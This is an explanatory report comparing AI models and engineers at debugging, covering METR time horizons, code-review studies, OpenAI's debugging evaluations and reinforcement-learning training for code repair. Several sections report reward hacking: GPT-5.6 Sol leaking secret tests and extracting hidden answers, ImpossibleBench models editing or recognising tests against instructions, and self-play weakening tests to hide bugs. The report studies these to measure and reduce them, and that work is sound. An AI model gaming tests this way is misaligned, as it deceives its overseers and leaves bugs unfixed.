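Relying on AI could also make developers worse at debugging in general. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 52 developers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap the paper reports as 17%. The group was also not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest this was because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, so this finding is less reliable than the overall result.

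Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors averaged 24%, while seven who asked only about concepts and resolved their own errors averaged 65%. The groups were tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the less able may have asked for more help. The experiment also covered only a single session with a new library, so it does not show that experienced engineers forget how to debug. Nobody in it had to debug a program that an agent had written.

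### Whether models share blind spots

A model that misunderstands a requirement when writing code may repeat the mistake when it checks the code. Having a different model check the code helps only if the two models tend to make different mistakes.

N-version programming, an old technique, also depends on errors being independent. Several teams write the same program independently, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. Suppose three versions each give a wrong answer for 10% of inputs. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together for only 2.8% of inputs. If the same bug causes all three to fail, the figure is 10%. An experiment by Knight and Leveson found that human teams shared many of their failures.

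*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared programs written with 23 models and five agent systems, and found that the failures fell into a few recurring types of bug. Most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification. When a description is unclear, different models can make the same wrong assumption, and a reviewer working from the same description may well accept it.

Two models that miss different errors should correct each other better than they correct themselves. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run code, and submitted a final program. The table shows how many of the 116 programs passed.

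| Writer | Draft alone | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 104 (26 repaired, 5 broken) | 98 (21 repaired, 6 broken) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 (3 repaired, 3 broken) | 96 (3 repaired, 13 broken) |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 faulty drafts. Claude repaired 26 of the same drafts, but that could be because it was the better programmer. On Claude's ten faulty drafts, the outside reviewer repaired no more than Claude did, and it broke many more of Claude's correct drafts. These results give little sign that a model misses bugs because it wrote the code itself, though ten drafts from Claude is a very small sample.

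A second model is not always worth adding. A GPT-5.5 draft reviewed by Claude cost 44 cents per problem, while Claude working alone cost 23 cents and solved two more problems. A reviewer that could run tests might break fewer correct programs, and a team could ask the reviewer for comments instead of a rewritten program.

A second review can also help simply because it is another attempt. On PROBE, five runs of one model found many more bugs than a single run, so a fair test has to compare reviews by two different reviewers with two reviews by the same reviewer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) made this comparison on 30 texts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Ten were code modules, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

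The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer rather than from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Claude was the best single reviewer on the code modules. The results are also less certain because Song could not verify some of the records of Claude's reviews.

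Planted errors are also a poor test of blind spots, because they do not come from the writer's own misunderstandings. Foresight-SWE would be a better test, because its defects come from real changes and agents often reproduce them. But Patel and colleagues had each model review only its own patches. Having models review each other's patches would show whether a different model finds more of the defects that the first one missed.

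## Models and engineers compared on the same work

By late 2026, the strongest AI models could finish self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. GPT-6 Astra solved 78% of a set of bugs that had each taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve. Neither result settles how models compare with engineers at debugging, because the first covers many kinds of software work besides debugging and the second includes only bugs that people had already solved.

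The people in these comparisons also differed. Some were skilled professionals who had never seen the code, some were experts in AI research, and some had worked on the same project for years.

### How METR times people

The best-known comparison of models and people on software work is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. Length here means how long a person needs for the task, not how long the model takes or can work unsupervised.

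METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people who attempted the tasks as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who average about five years of relevant experience. They generally work with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. According to an emptysqua.re review of METR's original paper, participants earned extra for speed or success. Their attempts failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

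METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it, which a single slow person affects less than an ordinary average. If three people succeed in one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is 3.7. If nobody attempted or completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

METR likens these people to a new hire or a freelance contractor, so its time horizon compares models with skilled newcomers. If a maintainer needed a third of a newcomer's time, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to only four hours of the maintainer's work.

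### From success rates to a horizon

In early 2026, METR's suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Each model attempted each task several times, and each attempt either passed or failed. To stop a large family from dominating the result, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

A curve then relates the model's success rate to the length of the task. The formula that METR gives can be written as follows:

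```
success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)
```

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person. METR fits the other two numbers, *h* and *b*, to the model's passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

To find the 80% horizon, set the success rate to 0.8. Then (*t* / *h*)^*b* must equal 1/0.8 − 1, or 0.25, which gives

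```
80% horizon = h × 0.25^(1/b)
```

Take a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which was METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and suppose that its slope is 0.6. Its 80% horizon is 12 × 0.25^1.67, or about 1 hour 11 minutes. The curve predicts these success rates:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80% |
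| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

With a slope of 1, the same model, with its 12-hour headline horizon, would have an 80% horizon of three hours. The 80% horizon can be a tenth of the headline figure, so it is the better guide for anyone who wants to hand a bug to an agent and rely on the result.

A model can succeed every time on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It also couldn't do some tasks that people finish quickly.

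Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made its fitted curve shallower. When METR counted all of the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

### The latest measurements

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling about every seven months. It has since grown faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, published on 20 November 2026, from evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

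*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an account in The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven months.

The two figures roughly agree with the earlier ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about seven months after Claude Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached about 46 hours by then. (The two measurements come from different suites, so this is only a rough check.)

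Models did much worse when the task called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In debugging, a test can check whether a form accepts 29 February 2000, but somebody has to judge whether an empty sidebar is a bug or whether a working patch belongs in the project.

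### Why the exact numbers are uncertain

Long tasks are expensive to create and to time. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. None took more than 30 hours. By May 2026, METR had warned that this suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the November update needed longer tasks.

The suite has so few long tasks that a handful can change a result. METR had published about 15% of the suite, and when it left those tasks out, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few AI research tasks that the model did particularly well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

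Cheating can matter even more. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with these attempts:

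| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting every attempt that involves cheating as a failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. But a patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug is still a failure for a team that needs the bug fixed.

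Equal increases in time horizon also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that tasks become steadily harder for models as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Many benchmark bugs fall within this 2-to-30-minute range, including those that annotators of SWE-bench Verified expected to take under 15 minutes. For these bugs, the time a person needs is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed.

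### The dispute over failed human attempts

METR counts models' failed attempts, but leaves out engineers' failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. Suppose four engineers look for a memory bug, one finds it in two hours, and the other three give up after eight. METR rates this as a two-hour task, the same as one that all four finished in two hours. A model that fails it is marked as failing a two-hour task, even though three of the four engineers also failed.

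*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the models' time horizons to account for failed human attempts. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% because tasks that many people fail now counted as longer, which would mean that METR underrates the models.

Other corrections would lower the models' horizons. METR estimates that about 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Many of the tasks recorded as longest therefore probably have times that came out too high by chance, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One method of correcting for this lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. If this correction and the upward one are both about right and don't overlap, they nearly cancel out.

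The growth rate is much more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models alike doesn't change the trend. METR's stronger engineers may have tended to attempt the harder tasks, though this hasn't been tested. If they did, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and horizons would be growing faster than the published rate.

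The horizon relates how often a model succeeds to how long successful people take, so even a perfect correction would not make it a direct comparison of models and engineers. Determining whether a model is more reliable than an engineer on two-hour bugs would also require knowing what share of engineers solve them.

### What a horizon says about debugging

METR's published time horizons combine software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, with no separate figure for debugging. One task in the suite, from a set of AI research problems called RE-Bench, is mainly a repair job. The agent receives a language model with scrambled embeddings (the numbers that represent each word) and has to restore its performance. Claude Opus 4.5 passed in half of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in all of its own. This is a large improvement between successive models, but only on a single task.

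Ordinary debugging may be harder for models than METR's headline time horizon suggests. METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored, whereas a bug report may leave out the most important requirements. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when scoring was automatic. The maintainers who reviewed patches in METR's other study reached a similar conclusion.

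A search that takes a long time isn't necessarily a long task in METR's sense. Finding one mistake in ten million words would take one person a very long time, but many people, or many copies of a model, could divide the text between them. METR's definition of a long task excludes such work. Its example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. On ChainSWE, agents that had to build on their own fixes struggled with something similar.

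### Hard bugs from OpenAI's own research

OpenAI has tested its models against bugs that its own specialists found difficult. The first version of the test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA), used past internal problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. OpenAI retired OPQA in July 2026, when it released GPT-5.6, because a review had found that some problems were unsolvable under the test's conditions. A low score could therefore reflect missing information as well as weak debugging.

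The replacement, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, contains 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve. A model may have to search a large codebase, inspect an experiment's records and work out why the experiment went wrong. The evaluation also includes six tasks that require the model to rediscover misbehaving models or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. These tasks resemble the search for unreported bugs.

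OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 78.05% for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to solving 32 of the 41 bugs. With so few bugs, the uncertainty range is about 63% to 88%. Astra did meaningfully better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten GPT-5.5, but the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna scored slightly below their predecessors.

This test comes closer than any other evidence to comparing models with top engineers on debugging. The people were specialists working on their own company's experiments, and they found the bugs hard. A model that solves about four fifths of such bugs is doing work that few engineers outside an AI laboratory could do.

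But the human score is automatically 100%, as on SWE-bench, because the test includes only bugs that at least one researcher solved. Astra might have solved some of the bugs that none of them did. A fairer test would give the 41 bugs to researchers from a different team, with the same files and a fixed time limit. Those researchers would probably score below 100%, and some might score below Astra.

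OpenAI concludes that research debugging is "not fully solved", and Astra scored below the level that the company treats as a sign of high capability in AI self-improvement.

### Choosing the next experiment

Debugging a hard failure requires choosing well what to try next. A developer with five possible causes and time for only two runs needs the runs that will rule out the most causes. *TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), measured a related skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or person designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent always ran them, which separates the choice of experiments from the ability to program them.

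Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task, a harder standard than the average attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempts, and models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The comparison covers only one part of debugging. The tasks are research problems in which an experiment can bring a gradual improvement, whereas a bug usually has a particular cause that the developer either finds or misses. The coding agent also did the practical work for both sides. An engineer with a live failure has to notice it, reproduce it and get access to the evidence before choosing an experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 found only about 72% of the faulty code in DistDebug-Bench, so it was not as good at locating faults as it was at choosing research experiments.

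### Engineers with and without AI

Another kind of experiment compares engineers who are allowed to use AI with engineers who are not. It measures how much a model helps engineers. That benefit can be small even if the model is good, because engineers have to explain the problem, read the answer and decide whether to trust it.

In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) compared how programmers debug with and without AI. Twenty-five programmers, including students and researchers, had up to two hours to repair nine small programs in Eiffel, a language in which programmers can state precisely what each routine must do. Ten could consult GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the other 15 worked without AI. An automatic prover checked every fix against the stated requirements, so a patch that left the fault in place could not pass just by satisfying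 a few tests.

The group without AI solved more tasks and submitted fewer incorrect solutions. AI seemed to save some time on the easier tasks, but nobody who used it solved the hardest one, a faulty search for the first occurrence of a number in a sorted list. Several participants experienced what the researchers call a hallucination loop, in which the model suggested a plausible fix, the prover rejected it, and the participant kept trying to make it work.

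Less experienced programmers did clearly better with AI, while experienced ones did somewhat better without it. Among those using AI, experienced programmers sent an average of five prompts and less experienced ones sent 25. Only one final solution contained code copied from the model, so participants mostly used it for guidance.

Huang and colleagues rightly avoid firm statistical conclusions from so few people. The model was weak even for its time and had probably seen little Eiffel, a rare language, in training. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a wrong suggestion can waste a programmer's time than of how well current agents debug code.

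METR ran a larger trial in 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task, and those who used it mostly worked with the code editor Cursor and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

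In one trial, experienced engineers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Even experts' opinions about how much time AI saves are poor evidence. The 19% isn't a figure for debugging, because the tasks included adding features and reorganising code as well as fixing bugs. But a model has the least to add when the engineer already knows where to look, and these engineers had the inside knowledge that METR's timed contractors lack.

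*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) reports METR's repeat of the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now finished about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks on which they expected it to help most, so the real benefit was probably larger. It is plausible that AI now speeds developers up instead of slowing them down, but the data don't show how large the effect is for bug fixes, and the tools have improved again since.

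### Speed and the cost of a fix

METR found that agents are typically several times as fast as people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and need to look up less. GPT-6 Astra took 14 minutes per task on SWEeper-Bench, while Böhme's engineers took about 48 minutes per bug on a different set of bugs.

The agent's time and fee are only part of the cost, because somebody usually has to check the patch. Suppose that engineers and reviewers both cost $100 an hour, and that an engineer spends 48 minutes on a patch, which reviewers accept 68% of the time, the rate for human patches in METR's study of maintainers. Suppose an agent's patch costs $3 and reviewers accept it half as often, or 34% of the time. If each rejected patch means starting again, the average cost of an accepted fix is the cost of one attempt and one review, divided by the acceptance rate:

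| Review time per patch | Cost per accepted fix, engineer | Cost per accepted fix, agent |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $154 | $82 |
| 30 minutes | $191 | $156 |
| 60 minutes | $265 | $303 |

The agent is cheaper than the engineer as long as a review takes less than about 44 minutes. Beyond that, reading its rejected patches costs more than the agent saves on writing. Making the model cheaper would barely help, since even running it for free would save less than $9 per accepted fix. Raising the agent's acceptance rate to the engineer's would halve its cost.

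The review time in such a calculation depends on how much of the diagnosis the reviewer must repeat. Diagnosis takes most of an engineer's time, so a reviewer who has to redo it to trust an agent's patch does most of the work of fixing the bug. A reviewer who already knows the code might need only a few minutes. Agents should save the most money where a maintainer can quickly recognise a correct fix, or where a reliable oracle can reject incorrect patches before review.

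The example may overstate an agent's chance of success on a second attempt, which it puts at 34%, because an agent that fails on a bug is likely to fail on it again. It also puts agents at a disadvantage by assuming that reviewers throw failed patches away. Reviewers usually ask for changes instead, and an agent can make them in minutes. Measured review times for both kinds of patch would be more useful than these assumptions.

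### The comparison by stage

In the table below, "typical engineers" are the professionals METR timed and the developers whose patches METR's maintainers reviewed, although both groups are probably better than average. "Top engineer" means a recognised expert on the kind of problem in question. None of the studies identified the top 1% of debuggers. "No data" means there is no comparison on the same or closely matched tasks.

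| Stage | Model against typical engineer | Model against top engineer | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a bug that nobody has reported | No data | Models find security flaws that specialists had missed, but agents report at most 21% of the bugs that maintainers later fix | Weak: people and models did not search under the same conditions |
| Reproducing a failure | No data | No data | None |
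| Locating the fault | No data; models are nearly perfect on short programs, but no engineers took the test | No data for this stage alone | None |
| Explaining the cause | No data | Claude Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as efficient as the best of the recruited experts at choosing research experiments | Indirect: one part of the work, on problems other than bugs |
| Patching | Behind in 2024 and 2025: maintainers accepted fewer AI patches than human ones | No data | Moderate, but the models are at least a year old |
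| Checking for regressions | No data; both break working code | No data | None |
| Whole bug, from failure to solution | No data on current models | GPT-6 Astra solves about 78% of bugs that OpenAI's researchers had all solved, given hours to days | Weak to moderate: 41 bugs, with a human score of 100% by construction |
| Self-contained software tasks of all kinds | Models complete tasks that take a skilled newcomer about a working week, though not reliably | No data | Strong for the rapid growth, weak for the exact length, and not specific to debugging |

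## How training and computing power have improved debugging

Training on bugs that come with tests has made AI models much better at repairing code. In one experiment from early 2026, the share of problems a model resolved rose from 6% to 58% as developers trained it on up to 60,000 examples. But this training usually rewards only passing the tests, and models sometimes pass them without fixing the bug.

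### What "scale" can mean

People who say that scale improves debugging may mean larger models, more training on debugging tasks, more computation per attempt, or more attempts.

A model's size is the number of its parameters, the values that training adjusts. *daVinci-Env* (2026) compared models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters after the same training, and the larger ones solved roughly 3 to 5 percentage points more tasks. It also concluded that larger models gain more from extra training, but the evidence is weak, since the larger model's lead grew only from 3.1 to 3.6 points in one harness and stayed at 5.2 in the other.

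More training has had a larger effect. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained a model to imitate records of expert repairs. Its resolve rate rose from 6.2% without these records to 57.8% with 60,000 of them, and the average number of steps per task fell from 115 to 94. The growth was roughly logarithmic, with each doubling of the data adding about the same number of points. *SWE-Dev* (2025) had found the same pattern, and its model reached 22.8% with 16,639 examples. SWE-Master's resolve rate began to level off after 48,000 examples, but the 14-billion-parameter model in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) was still improving at 150,000, so there is no fixed number at which such training stops helping.

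With more computation per attempt, models can reason longer, read more, and test and revise more times. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) let models submit a patch up to ten times and told them after each submission which tests had failed. This raised the average pass rate on SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. The models could also read the tests, which explains the high starting point. On SWEeper-Bench, extra time stopped helping after 40 minutes.

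The leading companies don't publish the size of their models or the details of their training, so outsiders can't tell how much each kind of scale contributed to the rise in SWE-bench scores since 2023. Most of the experiments below use open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, which score well below the best models.

### Learning from a test result

A model that only imitates recorded repairs learns from other people's or models' solutions. In reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts. A common version works like this:

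1. The model receives a codebase with a known bug, along with a description of the failure or a failing test.
2. It makes several separate attempts, say four, and each ends in a patch.
3. A program applies each patch to a fresh copy of the code and runs the tests.
4. Each attempt earns a reward, for example 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
5. The program compares each reward with the average for the group.
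6. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the commands and edits in above-average attempts more likely, and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose one of four attempts at the leap-year bug succeeds. The average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempt is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. If the successful attempt ran `is_leap_year(2000)` before editing anything, the model becomes more likely to run the code first on other bugs, without being instructed to.

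If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. When each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of a mixed group is

```
1 − s^4 − (1 − s)^4
```

A group of four attempts at a bug teaches the model something only if some attempts succeed and others fail. The chance of this is 84% for a bug the model fixes 40% of the time, but only 19% for one it fixes 5% of the time. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 63 such groups. All four attempts failed in 47 groups and succeeded in three, so 79% of the groups taught the model nothing.

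Debugging suits this method because a computer can grade the results, which it can't do in the same way for an essay or a software design. The computer can restore the faulty program exactly, run thousands of attempts in parallel and check each one without a person.

Like a SWE-bench score, though, the reward depends only on whether the patch passes the tests. A correct diagnosis earns nothing without a working patch, and a small or readable patch earns nothing extra. A model that reports it can't find the cause gets zero, as does one that submits a bad patch. Every task also starts from a known bug, so the model gets no practice at noticing bugs. These omissions closely match the weaknesses described in earlier sections, such as unnecessary edits, missed requirements and the empty sidebar in Focalboard. The reward is plausibly partly responsible, but none of those studies varied it to find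 out.

A single reward for a long attempt is also a crude signal. If an agent wastes 50 steps before finding the bug, training reinforces the wasted steps along with the useful ones. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gave partial credit for the share of failing tests that a patch fixed and the share of passing tests that it preserved. The model resolved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with these parts scored separately, and 48.6% with a method that did not separate them.

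### From planted faults to self-made bugs

Each training task needs a runnable copy of a codebase and at least one test that exposes the bug. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the supply of these tasks grew after early scarcity. SWE-Gym, a hand-curated collection, had 2,400 tasks from 11 Python projects. SWE-smith automated the process by planting faults in 128 projects and writing an issue report for each fault, producing 50,000 tasks. BugPilot had agents add features to existing programs and kept the cases in which they accidentally broke something, because accidental bugs look more like real ones than planted ones do.

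These methods do not adjust to the model being trained, so as it improves, more of the bugs become too easy to teach it anything. Wei and colleagues therefore had one 32-billion-parameter model both create and repair bugs. This approach, called self-play, had earlier produced superhuman programs for chess and Go.

In its first role, the model receives a working codebase and has to work out how to run the tests. It damages the code so that some tests fail, then removes or weakens tests to hide the damage. With the leap-year function, it might delete the 400-year exception and the test for 2000. In its second role, the model receives the damaged code and the missing tests, and has to make all the tests pass. Failed repairs become new bugs for it to fix.

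A program checks every bug before the model tries to repair it. The tests must pass on the original code, and some must fail on the damaged code. Every damaged file must also contribute to the failures, so the program restores the files one at a time and checks that each restoration makes at least one failing test pass.

The reward for creating a bug depends on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

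```
invalid bug:        −1
s = 0 or s = 1:     −0.8
otherwise:          1 − 1.8 × s
```

The model gets a reward of 0.55 for a bug that a quarter of attempts fix, and −0.35 for one that three quarters fix. This formula is meant to steer the model towards hard but solvable bugs, but results were almost as good when Wei and colleagues rewarded all valid bugs equally. They suspect that a success rate based on a few attempts is too noisy to learn from.

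The type of damage mattered more. When simply told to introduce a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and learned least from them. It learned more from deleting whole sections of code, and most from a mixture of deletions and reversals of past changes to the project.

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. It also beat training on human-written issue reports and tests for the same codebases. These results are impressive because both benchmarks use issue reports, and the model saw none during self-play. But some of its practice was closer to rewriting missing code than to diagnosing a subtle mistake, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge when they explain why they added the failed repairs.

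Socratic-SWE chooses its training bugs based on how the model fails. A second model reads records of earlier attempts and summarises recurring mistakes and successful strategies. The model in training uses these summaries to write new repair tasks. A task earns a higher reward if training on it would change the model's parameters in roughly the same direction as training on a trusted set of tasks.

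Xiao and colleagues compared this with their own version of self-play SWE-RL on a model with 9 billion parameters. Each of the first three rounds added 12,000 tasks. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified, in per cent:

| After round | Self-play SWE-RL | Socratic-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| 1 | 44.2 | 46.2 |
| 2 | 45.8 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 47.0 | 50.4 |
| 4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| 5 | 48.0 | 52.0 |

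Without the summaries, Socratic-SWE reached only 46.2% after three rounds, so most of its gain depended on them. Both methods had nearly stopped improving by the fifth round. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the fixed set of codebases, which offered fewer and fewer new kinds of bug. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports that explanation with experiments on mathematics and code. Adding new environments reduced errors fastest, and adding attempts at the same tasks reduced them slowest. With few environments, adding tasks barely reduced errors.

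Self-play also struggles with bugs that the model never fixes, because it has no successful attempt to learn from. Liang and colleagues used a stronger model as a teacher, which solved 17 of the 47 bugs that the student had failed to fix in four attempts. The student first imitated the teacher's successful repairs, then practised on bugs it could now fix some of the time. This training, which started from 101 real issues, raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7%, compared with 29.1% for self-play alone. The teacher scored 38.5%. Because the method needs a stronger teacher, it is useful for small models but less useful to a company whose model is already the best.

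### Many attempts, one patch

Running a trained model several times also raises the chance of getting a correct patch. If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of producing one, the probability that five attempts all fail is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so at least one patch is correct about 92% of the time.

Someone still has to pick a correct patch from among the attempts, and choosing at random brings the success rate back to 40%. Suppose instead that an automatic check accepts every correct patch but also a quarter of the wrong ones, and the user submits one of the accepted patches at random. Of every 100 attempts, the check accepts 40 correct patches and 15 wrong ones, so an accepted patch is correct 73% of the time (40 out of 55).

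| Attempts | At least one correct patch | Correct when chosen at random | Correct when chosen with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 40% | 58% |
| 5 | 92% | 40% | 71% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 40% | 73% |

After five attempts, a better check on the patches helps far more than further attempts do. One such check is a test that reproduces the failure, but it also accepts some bad patches, as it did with the Linux kernel crashes.

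Real attempts are also not independent, because a model that misunderstands a bug once will often misunderstand it again. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a randomly chosen attempt by Qwen3-Coder-30B succeeded 39.6% of the time on SWE-bench Verified. If the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, 16 attempts would have produced a correct patch for practically every task, but they produced one for only 65.6%. Even a perfect check could not have helped with the remaining third, because none of the 16 patches was correct.

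Methods for choosing among several attempted fixes vary widely in quality. In *SWE-World* (2026), one attempt resolved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Choosing among eight with a model trained to predict test results raised this to 68.2%, but two older selection methods reached only 59.4% and 59.6%. In *SWE-HERO*, choosing among 32 attempts per task gained 4.5% with the 32-billion-parameter model and up to 7.9% with smaller ones, well short of what a perfect choice would have achieved. Selection is difficult partly because models tend to be overconfident when they score patches, as *SWE-Replay* (2026) points out.

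*Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) describes a way to choose among four patches without using tests or scores. The model rereads each patch, and the method submits the one that produces the pattern of internal activity in the model most similar to the others'. This takes little extra computation, but if most of the patches reflect the same misunderstanding, the method will tend to choose a wrong one.

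### Passing the tests without fixing the bug

A model that can see the tests can also pass them without fixing the bug, either by changing the tests or by writing code that recognises them and returns whatever they expect. Any training program or selector that relies on those tests will count such a patch as a success.

Zhong and colleagues measured cheating by giving models impossible tasks. They altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to contradict the descriptions. In the leap-year case, the description would call 2000 a leap year, but the altered test would require `is_leap_year(2000)` to return "false". A second version of each task kept the original test as well, so the function would have to return both "true" and "false" for the same year. The researchers told the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any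 pass counted as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. The second figure is stronger evidence of cheating, because a model given a single altered test might treat the description as out of date, but no program can satisfy two contradictory tests without cheating. On short programming exercises with one altered test, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

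These rates show that many models will put passing a test ahead of following an explicit instruction. They don't measure how often models cheat on ordinary bugs, which usually have an honest solution. Repeated feedback makes cheating more common. The ten submissions that raised the honest pass rate by three points also raised the cheating rate on contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

Several remedies worked, at least partly:

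- Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only kept honest performance up and stopped models from editing them, though not from writing code that recognised them.
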